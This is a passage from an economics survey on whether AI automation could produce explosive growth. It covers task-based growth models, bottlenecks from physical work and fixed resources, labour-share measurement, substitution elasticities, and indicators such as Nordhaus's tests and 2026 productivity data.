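Jones and Tonetti then use this history to simulate the future. They add a research sector that turns goods into ideas, so automating production also automates research. Better ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and provides more goods for research.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth of income per person only rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the second simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must keep doing some essential tasks forever. Slides Jones presented in May 2026 contain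 slightly faster versions of both simulations, with growth of 13% by 2040 in the second.

The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are better understood as years since machines began to improve that quickly. Forty years is still a long time for an explosion to take, given how strong the feedback is.

The strength of the feedback depends on the labour share. Jones and Tonetti measure it by Φ, which, like γ in the loop between capital and ideas, must be above one for growth to be hyperbolic. A 1% increase in research input eventually yields a third of a per cent more ideas. In the first simulation, 1% more ideas makes people 0.5% more productive at their tasks and machines 4.13% more productive at theirs. The improvement in machines raises output in proportion to capital's share, and the extra investment then divides the gain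 by labour's share. When capital's share has settled at 36.4%, this gives

Φ = 1/3 × [0.5 + 4.13 × 0.364/0.636] = 0.95

Growth therefore approaches a steady rate of 19% a year with population growth of 1%, but so slowly that this rate has little bearing on this century. In the second simulation, the 4.13 becomes 9.96 and Φ is about 2.

With the other numbers unchanged, Φ would reach one if labour's share were 62.3% instead of 63.6%. That difference is well within the uncertainty about the labour share, and the result also changed between drafts of the paper. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found a Φ of 1.40, which made growth explosive even if AI only continued the historical pattern. In March they lowered the elasticity to 0.3, and growth in that case no longer exploded unless machines eventually took over every task. The forecast for 2060 changed little,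 with income 19% above trend in the January draft and 13% above it in March. If automation keeps to its historical pace, slow growth over the next few decades is a fairly robust prediction, but we can't tell from the model whether growth eventually explodes.

Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people always do 3% of tasks. Growth explodes in the first case and eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in the second, the rate at which people improve. But at the historical pace of automation, growth in the two cases would be indistinguishable for about 75 years.

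### How fast automation would have to be

Weak links are only a permanent obstacle if they stay in human hands. Davidson and colleagues work out how fast AI has to take over new tasks to prevent its exponent from shrinking. In the formula for η, AI labour's exponent is constant if

x^(1/θ) × (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ)

is constant. Raising this to the power θ gives a simpler expression, x × (C/L)^(1−θ). If C/L grows at a rate g, the second factor grows at (1−θ) × g, so x has to fall at that rate or faster. In other words, the ratio of human to automated tasks must fall at least 1−θ times as fast as AI labour per person rises.

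Suppose θ is 0.5, AI does half of labour's tasks, and AI labour per person grows by 20% a year. The ratio x then has to fall by about 9% a year, so AI would need to do 71% of the tasks after ten years, 86% after twenty and 94% after thirty. If θ were 0.3 instead, x would have to fall by 12% a year.

By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the ratio of human to machine tasks in American business fell from 2.0 in 1950 to 0.23 in 2023, or about 3% a year. At that pace, AI's exponent would stay constant only if AI labour per person grew by no more than about 6% a year with θ = 0.5, or 4% with θ = 0.3. Anyone who expects AI labour to multiply quickly and remain valuable must expect automation to go much faster than it has in the past. If growth accelerates, AI labour grows faster each year, and automation has to accelerate with it.

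A constant exponent makes growth hyperbolic only if it is high enough to satisfy the four-sector condition. But if x falls faster than required, η rises towards one and the feedback gets stronger.

The condition must eventually fail if AI can never do some of the tasks. If people keep 5% of labour's tasks, x can't fall below 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, but C/L can keep rising. With θ = 0.5, η falls to one half when there are 361 units of AI labour per worker, and to 1% when there are about 36,000. From then on, more AI labour adds almost nothing, and growth depends on people getting better at the remaining 5% of tasks.

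If some tasks can never be automated, growth cannot accelerate for ever, but the economy could still become many times richer before those tasks held it back. With 95% of tasks automated, effective labour could reach 400 times the human workforce if θ is 0.5, or 72 times if θ is 0.3. Output would rise in the same proportion once capital had caught up.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, argues that once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering, however low it is. The post reports that Jones's latest figure for this elasticity is 0.2. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker by around 2030 and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. It also accepts that Jones's model would produce similar growth if it assumed equally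 fast automation.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of that work include looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. The blog Bayesian Investor answers that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, too recently for the change to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. Its main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on its own. Those measurements mostly cover software and other computer work, and the blog assumes that the trend extends to physical work.

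### Automation driven by data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, use training data to explain why machines learn some tasks before others, which Jones and Tonetti's model does not explain. In their model, people and machines generate data whenever they perform a task, and the data make machines better at that task. Firms automate the task once machines are cheap enough relative to people. Workers therefore help to train the machines that replace them, and some companies already record how their employees work for this purpose.

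In this model, a low elasticity of substitution between tasks (θ) helps automation. Suppose that 1% more data on a task makes machines d% more productive at it. The task becomes cheaper, and its output rises by θ × d% relative to other tasks. New data are a by-product of output, so they rise by the same percentage. If θ × d is below one, a task with twice as much data as another generates less than twice as much new data, so the other task gradually catches up and machines eventually take over almost all tasks. With θ = 0.5, this happens unless d is above 2. If tasks are easy to substitute, firms can expand the tasks with plenty of data and neglect the rest, and automation may stop partway.

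Weak links, the tasks that hold back output, must still be done in large quantities, and doing them produces the training data needed to automate them.

Data for one task can also help with another. Farboodi and colleagues find that if a chain of these spillovers connects every task to every other, machines eventually take over almost all tasks, whatever the values of θ and d. But this can take a long time. If spillovers are strong within a core of data-rich industries and weak elsewhere, machines may quickly take over the core while people do most of the work in the rest of the economy for years. Rapid progress in the core can even delay automation elsewhere.

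The speed of automation also depends on investment. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share were proportional to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20 but take another 20 years to halve again. That would be too slow to satisfy Davidson and colleagues' condition if AI labour grew at a constant rate. People would keep the last tasks because machines would be too expensive to use for them, even where machines could do the work.

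If the economy can invest in more capital, however, the extra capital raises output, which generates more data and lets machines do more tasks. Farboodi and colleagues show that output then becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, data have steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. Wages level off because people lose tasks as fast as rising productivity increases the value of the ones they keep.

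This answers the objection that some weak links will survive because the economy depends on them so much. It doesn't show that they will be automated soon, and the model assumes that enough data will eventually make machines good at any task. Jones and Tonetti drop that assumption in their scenario where humans permanently do 3% of tasks. Laws or personal preferences that favour human work, as in childcare or professional sport, would also stop some tasks from being automated, however much data companies collected.

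### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The most direct evidence would be a new count of the tasks that people still do. In Jones and Tonetti's data, people did 19% of tasks in 2023. If firms go on automating 1.7% of the remainder each year, people will still do about 15% in 2035. At 4% a year, roughly the historical rate in the computer industry, they will do about 12%. Bayesian Investor's forecast implies a figure much closer to zero, at least for the tasks that growth depends on. A new count could easily detect a fall that large, but the estimates are so uncertain that it probably couldn't distinguish 15% from 12%. It would have to measure the tasks that firms have handed over, not just benchmark results, because a firm may still need a person to check the AI's work or deal with exceptions.

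Income data provide a second test. Under competition, η is also AI's share of firms' total spending on human and AI labour. Suppose that θ is 0.5, AI does half of labour's tasks and AI labour per person rises from 1 to 10. If AI takes over no new tasks, its share falls from 50% to 9%. The share stays at 50% only if AI's fraction of the tasks rises to 76%. If the share fell while AI labour grew rapidly, that would therefore be strong evidence that the effect of weak links outweighs the effect of automating new tasks.

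So far this test favours neither side. Spending on AI computing has risen very quickly, but both views predict such a rise as long as AI labour is too scarce to do all the work it is capable of. The income share also measures the bottleneck accurately only if AI's price reflects what it adds to output, which may not be true while AI companies are selling at a loss or have market power.

Economists can also look at where automation is spreading. Fast automation of programming is compatible with both views, since Farboodi and colleagues' core of data-rich industries could automate quickly while other work changed slowly. Evidence from jobs that produce little digital data would be more informative, especially if AI trained on other work became good at them with little extra training. Self-driving cars show that this can take a long time. Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since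 driverless cars raced across a desert in a 2005 contest. If another task like driving went from a successful demonstration to widespread use in only two or three years, that would be a good reason to doubt forecasts based on the historical pace.

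## The view that physical work and fixed resources limit the effect

Much of the work that machines have been slow to take over is physical. An AI system can work out why a boiler has failed, but someone still has to go to the house and replace the part. Land, minerals and energy also limit growth, because investment can't increase the total that nature supplies. Economists who stress these limits can accept that AI may soon do all the thinking in an economy and still expect growth to settle at a steady rate.

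### Splitting labour's exponent

Labour's exponent covers both cognitive work, which a person could do through a screen, and physical work, which requires a body on the spot. Suppose that 0.4 of the 0.6 is cognitive and 0.2 is physical:

Y = A × K^0.4 × N^0.4 × P^0.2

where N is cognitive work and P is physical work. While people do both, investment can increase only K, and output per person grows at g_A/0.6. AI without robots takes over N and leaves P to people. Firms can then add to K and N by investing, and with a constant population long-run growth follows from

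g_Y = g_A + 0.8 × g_Y, so g_Y = g_A / 0.2

With productivity growth of 1.2% a year, growth eventually rises from 2% to 6%. At the saving and depreciation rates used before, it would be about 2.8% just after the change and 3.8% after 25 years. It never passes 6% unless productivity growth increases.

The exponents correspond to income shares, so earnings are a better guide to the split than numbers of workers. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that manual occupations have 44% of American employment but only 30% of earnings, which would make the physical exponent 0.18. That is probably too low, because surgeons and teachers aren't manual workers but have to be physically present. About 40% of workers couldn't work from home even at the height of the pandemic. If they earned 40% of wages, the exponent would be 0.24 and long-run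 growth would be 5%.

### Do people keep a share of income?

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) proves that people can keep a constant share of income however much computing the economy has. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that perception and movement are harder for machines than logic. In Bara's theorem, output is a Cobb-Douglas mix of cognitive and physical work, with no other capital. AI does the cognitive work, but at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of computing, so the supply of physical work depends on the human workforce. Under competition, people's share of income settles at the exponent on physical work. In the running example, it would fall from 60% to 20% and stay there.

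People don't always keep the whole 20% share just because machines can't do one physical task. If physical tasks also combine in Cobb-Douglas form and machines learn half of them by weight, people keep only 10%. They keep the full 20% if the remaining tasks are so hard to replace that they limit all physical work.

Bara's paper is a response to Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, which reaches the opposite conclusion. Restrepo assumes that computing can eventually do every kind of work at some finite cost, including physical work, for which computers control machines. Once it does every kind of work, computing and people simply add up, as capital and people did in Hanson's model. If the economy has Q units of computing and replacing each of its L workers would take e units, people's share of income is

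e × L / (Q + e × L)

People's share of income falls toward zero as computing capacity, Q, grows. Restrepo puts the world's current capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and the capacity needed to match one person at 10^15 or more. Matching a billion workers would therefore take at least 10^24 operations a second, a thousand times today's capacity. By the formula, people would earn half of all income when computing had grown a thousandfold, and 1% when it had grown about a hundred thousandfold. If capacity doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips has been doing, their share would fall from half to 1% in five or six years.

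The two results differ because Bara assumes that the cost of automating some physical task is infinite. A finite cost, however high, would only delay the fall in people's share, because rising wages would eventually make automation worthwhile, as they do in Hanson's model of machine workers.

The timing in Bara's numerical example depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations, an hour of physical work takes 10^21, and computing grows by about 22% a year. AI can then replace all cognitive work after 11.5 years and starts to replace physical work after 92. In between, people earn half of all income. But the example starts with 10^22 operations a year, while Bara estimates that the world's AI computing is 10^22 operations per second. It also has a workforce of only half a million. With the units corrected and a workforce of 180 million,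 AI starts to replace physical work after 35 years, or after between eight and nine if computing doubles every ten months.

However, robots need bodies as well as computing, and the bodies have become cheaper much more slowly. According to Kording and Marinescu, the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and costs about $20,000 now. Its price has halved every 13 years, while the price of a given AI task has recently halved about every six months.

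Restrepo's model also rules out a growth explosion, even when AI does all scientific research. But this follows from the assumption that computing grows at a rate set outside the model. Unlike in the four-sector model, research can't make computing grow faster, so the result is not evidence against acceleration. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) recommend that future models explain the growth of computing instead of assuming it.

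Thompson and colleagues also point out that growth may not require AI to do everything. People wouldn't watch machines play professional sport in place of athletes, but the rest of the economy can grow without more athletes. But as people become richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. If much of this spending goes to work done in person, the physical exponent could rise over time and slow growth.

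### Intelligence saturation

Physical work doesn't necessarily keep growth slow in a Cobb-Douglas economy. If AI does all cognitive work and AI labour grows by 20% a year regardless of how fast the economy grows, the earlier formula for AI labour gives long-run growth of 2% + ⅔ × 20%, or about 15% a year. Physical work limits growth more tightly only if physical and cognitive work are hard to substitute for each other.

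Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose tasks can be done remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching. Each sector has its own capital, and workers move freely between the two. Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between the sectors at 0.6. Nobody has measured it directly, so they use an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing.

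With an elasticity of 0.6, output is

Y = [τ × P^(−2/3) + (1−τ) × I^(−2/3)]^(−3/2)

where P and I are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors and τ is the weight on the physical sector. As I grows without limit, its term disappears and output approaches P × τ^(−3/2). With τ = 0.2, that is 11.2 times physical production. Kording and Marinescu call this limit intelligence saturation.

The main simulation raises the fraction of intelligence tasks that AI does from zero to one, while the stocks of AI and physical capital stay constant. Output rises throughout, but wages rise and then fall. More intelligence makes physical workers more productive, but people who lose intelligence tasks move into physical jobs, where more workers share the same equipment. With the published parameters, output ends up almost six times as high as without automation. The wage peaks about a third above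 its initial level and finishes about 8% above it.

Kording and Marinescu suggest that computers had already automated about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. In their model, going from that level to full automation lowers the wage by almost a fifth. This result is sensitive to the parameters, two of which they chose so that wages would rise and then fall. If the physical sector's weight is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise all the way to full automation.

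In a second set of simulations, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years and AI capital keeps growing. Wages rise quickly and then level off if AI capital doubles every six months, and rise more slowly but don't fall if it doubles every two years. When the two sectors are easier to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 1.33, slow AI growth makes wages fall before full automation and leads to unlimited growth afterwards.

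The ceiling on output depends on the assumption that physical capital never grows. After full automation in the main simulation, unlimited AI would multiply output by a further 3.2. If firms could also build unlimited physical capital, the ceiling would be almost five times higher, even though people still did all the physical labour. The saturation argument is therefore stronger for the first few years of rapid AI progress than for the decades in which investment can respond.

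The evidence for saturation is also indirect. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to growth at its peak, despite enormous gains in computing. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and a 2024 survey found savings of 1.4% across all American workers. These figures fit the theory, but the tools available then couldn't do most of the work, which would also have kept the figures small.

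### Land and other fixed inputs

Now suppose that robots can do all the physical work too. Output would be proportional to capital, as in Hanson's model, if capital and labour were the only inputs. But production also uses land and natural resources. Write W for these fixed inputs and F for capital, AI labour and human labour combined:

Y = A × F^ᾱ × W^(1−ᾱ)

The exponent 1−ᾱ is the fixed inputs' share of income. In the long run F grows in step with output, and W doesn't grow at all, so

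g_Y = g_A + ᾱ × g_Y, which gives g_Y = g_A / (1−ᾱ)

This is Solow's formula with land in place of labour. A constant g_A now produces steady growth, whereas the same economy without land would grow double-exponentially. The fixed input stops the acceleration in principle, but growth can still be fast. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5% and see no clear rise in it. With a share of 5%, growth is twenty times g_A, or 24% a year if productivity grows by 1.2% a year.

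Even with constant productivity, the drag from fixed resources is weak, because each doubling of capital lowers output per unit of capital by only 3.4%. An economy that starts by growing at 21% a year, as in the earlier case of AI workers at $10,000 each, would stop growing only after its capital had increased more than a hundred trillion times. If the fixed share were 10%, growth would still continue until capital had increased 16 million times. The Cobb-Douglas formula shouldn't be trusted over such large increases, but the calculation shows that a small, constant share can't by itself make resources an urgent limit.

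Land matters more for wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which a fixed input has a 10% share. This input eventually lowers the return on new capital to the minimum that savers accept, and capital stops growing if productivity is constant. Automation continues, and machines can eventually do so many tasks that labour is no longer scarce. Wages in the simulation peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain too complex for machines. Without the fixed input, a large enough supply of such tasks could keep wages rising for ever.

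### Why automated research can restore acceleration

All these steady rates require g_A to be constant. If machines also do research, the loop between capital and ideas applies, but the labour exponent in its denominator becomes the combined exponent on everything that investment can't increase. With diminishing returns in research (β) of 3.1, growth is hyperbolic if the fraction of research that machines do exceeds 3.1 times that exponent.

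| Inputs that investment can't increase | Combined exponent | Long-run growth if g_A stays at 1.2% | Research that machines must do for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human labour | 0.60 | 2.0% | impossible |
| Physical labour and land | 0.25 | 4.8% | 78% |
| Physical labour alone | 0.20 | 6.0% | 62% |
| Land alone | 0.05 | 24.0% | 16% |

Growth could therefore accelerate without limit while people did all the physical work in the production of goods, but only if machines did most of the research. Research also needs physical work. Suppose this accounts for 30% of researchers' labour, the same as manual occupations' share of earnings, and equipment has the exponent of 0.20 that Douglas and Verstyuk found. Machines could then do at most 76% of research, just short of the 78% in the second row. None of these numbers is accurate to within two percentage points, so the difference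 is too small to show whether machines could do enough of the research.

If land is the only limit, the research condition is easy to meet. The exponent of 0.20 on laboratory equipment is above 16%, so robots that could do all ordinary work would make growth hyperbolic even if people remained the only researchers.

Fixed inputs matter even less in the four-sector model of Davidson and colleagues. In their 2026 table of thresholds, adding a fixed factor raises the share of labour's tasks that AI has to do in every sector from 13% to 14%. The change is small because a fixed input in goods production affects neither the software term nor the hardware term. If land takes five points from capital's exponent, for example, the total falls from 7.53 to 7.41.

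### If resources are hard to replace

A constant 5% share for resources is a strong assumption. Thompson and colleagues warn that scarce materials, space and energy could still hold back an economy in which AI does all the work. If the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs is below one, the resource share rises as the other inputs become abundant, just as people's share rose when their tasks became the bottleneck.

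The next table starts from a share of 5% and adds capital and AI labour without adding resources. The second column shows when the share reaches 32%, the point at which the loop between capital and ideas can no longer sustain acceleration, even if machines do all the research. The third column shows the greatest possible rise in output if technology doesn't improve.

| Elasticity between resources and other inputs | Growth in other inputs before acceleration ends | Greatest possible rise in output |
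|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6,700-fold | 160,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 9-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.6-fold | 3.6-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.3, resources would stop the acceleration almost as soon as it began. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates for energy are often well below one over short periods but much higher over long ones. They suspect that the resource share has stayed low only because improving technology has kept increasing what the same resources can produce. A very fast expansion would leave less time for such improvements, so the low short-run elasticities may apply.

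The physical supply of energy and metals is a less immediate problem. Trammell and Korinek point out that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, and that rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations. But if energy use rose in step with output at 24% a year, it would equal that sunlight in about 40 years. After that, growth would depend on using energy more efficiently.

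Once resources limit production, output can grow only as fast as the technology for using them efficiently improves. Trammell and Korinek show that growth then eventually slows if returns to research are below one, even with production and research fully automated. The estimate for general technology is 0.32. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of acceleration first, while the resource share is low.

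The four-sector model is less pessimistic, because chips and software have higher returns. Suppose resources take all income, so that extra capital and AI labour add nothing to output directly, and general research makes resources go further at its usual rate. The condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

f × (1 + 5 + 0.32) > 1

where f is the automated share in each research sector. The threshold is 15.8%, still not far above 13%. AI labour multiplies through better chips and software, and the extra AI researchers then find ways to save resources.

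This depends on hardware continuing to improve as it did in the past. Thompson and colleagues cite figures showing that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, which run most AI, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If the return to hardware research fell from 5 to 1, the threshold would rise from 15.8% to 43%. Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs to eventually limit the production of ideas as well as goods. If they are right, even fully automating research couldn't sustain the acceleration indefinitely.

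## Which labour share to use, and what the data show

Most of the examples so far have used a labour exponent of 0.6, but official measures now put American workers' share of income well below 60%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 52.7% of the non-farm business sector's output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that a broader Commerce Department measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6%, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

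### Why published figures differ

The same economy can have a labour share of 50% or 70%, depending on what statisticians count. Suppose total income is 100, divided roughly as in recent American accounts. Employees receive 50 and self-employed people 7. Taxes on production, such as sales taxes, take 7, and depreciation takes 16. The remaining 20 is profits, interest and rent.

| Measure | Calculation | Labour share |
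|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay as a share of all income | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Counting two thirds of self-employed income as pay | 54.7 / 100 | 55% |
| Also leaving out taxes on production | 54.7 / 93 | 59% |
| Also leaving out depreciation | 54.7 / 77 | 71% |

Self-employment makes the labour share hard to measure because a plumber who owns a van earns both a wage and a return on the van, and the accounts record only the total. The two-thirds split in the table is a common rule of thumb. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in their sector.

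The labour share also depends on which sectors are counted. The non-farm business sector leaves out government and owner-occupied housing. Including government raises the labour share because the accounts record almost no return on government capital, while including housing lowers it because they record rent but no labour.

Germany's usual measure of the labour share divides employees' pay by national income after depreciation and taxes on production, and has been roughly 70% in recent years. On that definition, the American example gives 50/77, or 65%, so most of the apparent gap between the two countries comes from the definitions.

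The third row of the table best matches the growth models. Their saving equation subtracts depreciation separately, so Y must be output before depreciation, and taxes on production don't pay for either input. This is why models tend to use about 0.6, and Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from a labour share of 60%. A model that measured output after depreciation, as Solow's did, would need about 0.7.

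The choice of labour share hardly affects the 13% threshold for automating all four sectors, but it matters more for the feedback loop between capital and ideas. For growth to accelerate when machines do all the research, firms would have to automate about 39% of labour's tasks in production if labour's exponent starts at 0.527, 46% if it starts at 0.6, and 54% if it starts at 0.7.

### What a falling share can mean

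A fall in the labour share from 60% to 54% could have at least three causes:

- **Automation.** Machines take over a tenth of labour's tasks, and the human exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.54.
- **Market power.** Firms raise prices to 11% above cost. For every 100 of revenue, they now have costs of 90, and workers get 60% of that, or 54. The exponent is still 0.6.
- **Measurement.** Statisticians start to count firms' spending on software and research as investment instead of a running cost. Measured output rises from 100 to 111 and pay stays at 60, which is now 54% of the total.

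The American accounts made this last change for software in 1999 and for research in 2013.

Market power can make income shares a poor guide to exponents. In Yango's model of automation and ageing, human and AI labour have a combined exponent of 0.67, but firms charge 11% more than their costs, so the two kinds of labour together receive only 60% of output.

Economists can separate market power from automation by comparing pay with firms' costs instead of their revenue. Pay is still 60% of costs in the market-power example (54 out of 90), but falls to 54% in the automation example. This comparison is difficult because most firms own their buildings and machines, so economists have to estimate what this capital costs them each year.

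In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American non-financial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%, while their labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%. These figures don't show why profits grew so much faster than pay. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind these profits mostly predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, and thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer firms. Labour shares in rich countries have been falling since the 1980s, which is consistent with his view.

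Even a fall in the labour share caused entirely by AI wouldn't show that hyperbolic growth was near. The four-sector condition depends mostly on research, and the United States spends only about 3.5% of GDP on research and development. If labour's exponent in research is 0.8, as Douglas and Verstyuk's figures suggest, replacing every researcher in the country with AI would directly lower the labour share by only about three percentage points. Automating a fifth of hardware research would be enough to cross the threshold under Davidson and colleagues' calibration, but it would barely change the labour share.

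### How easily capital replaces labour

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) tests the Cobb-Douglas assumption that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, using 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average estimate is 0.9 when each study has equal weight, which seems to support Cobb-Douglas.

But the less precise estimates tended to be larger. If researchers published all their results, an estimate's size should not depend on its precision. Researchers with noisy data probably published mainly the estimates large enough to be statistically significant. Correcting for this publication bias lowers the average estimate to 0.5.

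Gechert and colleagues also recorded 71 features of the studies' data and methods. They gave more weight to studies that compared industries instead of countries and that used information about the return on capital as well as wages. This lowered the average further, to 0.3, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.6. They accept that choosing the best methods is subjective, but conclude that the evidence "emphatically rejects" the Cobb-Douglas function.

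A lower elasticity makes the first effect of AI labour much smaller. The next table shows what happens if effective labour rises tenfold in an economy where labour starts with 60% of income.

| Elasticity between capital and labour | Rise in output, capital unchanged | Share of income for human and AI labour, capital unchanged | Rise in output once capital has also risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
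| 1 | 4.0-fold | 60% | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.2-fold | 13% | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 0.7% | 10-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a sudden abundance of AI labour would make equipment and buildings the scarce input, and most income would go to their owners until investment caught up. The long-run gain is the same in every row because investment can increase both inputs. The low estimates therefore weaken forecasts of a quick boom more than forecasts of lasting growth.

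Whether people hold back growth in the long run depends on a different elasticity, the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour. Yango notes that direct estimates of it are scarce and uses estimates for capital and labour as a guide. The estimates in one survey centre on 0.4–0.6, newer work finds 0.5–0.7, and even the estimates economists have used to explain the falling labour share reach only about 1.3.

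In Yango's model, as in Edhan and Hellman's, more AI lowers wages only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is above 1/α, which is about 3 when α is 0.33. Yango therefore considers it implausible that AI will lower wages, and cautiously assumes an elasticity of 2. Hanson's machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, which implies an infinite elasticity, far above existing estimates.

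But an elasticity above one is enough to make growth independent of human labour, even if AI doesn't lower wages. Suppose the elasticity is 2, as Yango assumes, and AI labour rises from one unit per worker to a hundred. People's share of labour income falls from 50% to 9%, but wages rise by almost 80%, even if the stock of other capital doesn't change. If AI labour kept growing, people's share would approach zero while their wages kept rising. Yango doesn't examine this possibility because the AI improvements in the model are temporary.

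Growth therefore depends mainly on whether the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour is above or below one. Most of the borrowed estimates are below one, which supports the view that hard-to-automate tasks will keep growth slow.

Economists who expect acceleration can reply that these estimates describe past machines. A loom or a lorry needs someone to operate it, so the data show how firms combined workers with equipment that couldn't work alone. Trammell and Korinek accept that capital and labour are hard to substitute today and ask whether AI will change that. The change could be sudden. In their version of Hanson's model, the elasticity is exactly one until firms start to build machine workers, and from then on extra capital can replace people perfectly. An estimate of the elasticity made just before that point would be correct but soon out of date.

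This reply shows that old estimates can't rule out a change, but it gives no evidence that one will happen. Better evidence would come from jobs where AI has become cheaper but its abilities have changed little. In those jobs, firms' spending on AI relative to pay should rise if the elasticity is above one and fall if it is below one.

### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; final version 2021) proposed tests of whether information technology was about to make growth explosive. In an illustrative simulation, the workforce is constant, capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years and passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

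Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 doesn't change its conclusions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's original six. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the Stanford readings of July 2026.

| What should rise before an explosion | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
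|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour, to above one | Ambiguous: close to one | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth | Negative: well below its 1950s peak | No change from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital relative to output, at an increasing rate | Negative: slowly falling | Dropped because the ratio could move either way |
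| Information technology's share of capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

The dates for the two positive tests come from extending past trends. Nordhaus found that the share of income not going to labour was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year and would reach 80% around 2100. That share is now 47.3% in the non-farm business sector. At the same pace, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%, so the projected date has hardly changed since Nordhaus calculated it.

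The ratio of capital to output is an unreliable test because it could fall in a growth explosion. Nordhaus measured capital by how much it could do, so better computers counted as more capital. Measuring capital by cost can make the ratio behave very differently. In Erdil and Besiroglu's data for 2019, American capital was worth 3.5 years' output. In the earlier example where AI workers cost $10,000 each and the capital stock grows by 21% a year, capital would be worth about nine months' output. The Stanford researchers dropped the test for this reason, noting that the ratio might rise at first and fall later.

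The Stanford researchers use data from before 2020 to simulate how much each indicator would vary without a lasting change from its 2010 level. They call a reading "strong evidence" if it is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values, and "mild evidence" if it is between the 80th and 95th. In July, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. Chance alone would put two or three of the twelve at mild or above.

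The count of six still overstates the evidence, because three of the six measure information technology and intellectual property as parts of the capital stock and therefore overlap. The method also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The two strong readings, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of assets, both continue trends that began long before generative AI. The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation.

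One of the neutral indicators tests the idea of machines building machines more directly, by measuring the share of spending on a product that goes to capital along the whole supply chain. Suppose a server costs $100. Its manufacturer pays $20 to workers, keeps $40 as a return on capital and spends $40 on parts. If half the spending on parts also goes to capital, the indicator is 60%. It would reach 100% if machines could make servers from raw materials without any human work. For electronics, the indicator is flat or falling slightly.

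These results are evidence against an acceleration already well under way, but weaker evidence against one that starts in research. Trammell and Korinek point out that if AI automates research first, the economy could change quickly with little warning in conventional statistics.

### AI investment and productivity in 2026

American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but one quarter is a poor guide. The preliminary estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth has recovered from the weak previous cycle to about its long-run average. Productivity in manufacturing, the sector that would have to build machine workers, has grown by only 0.3%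 a year since 2019.

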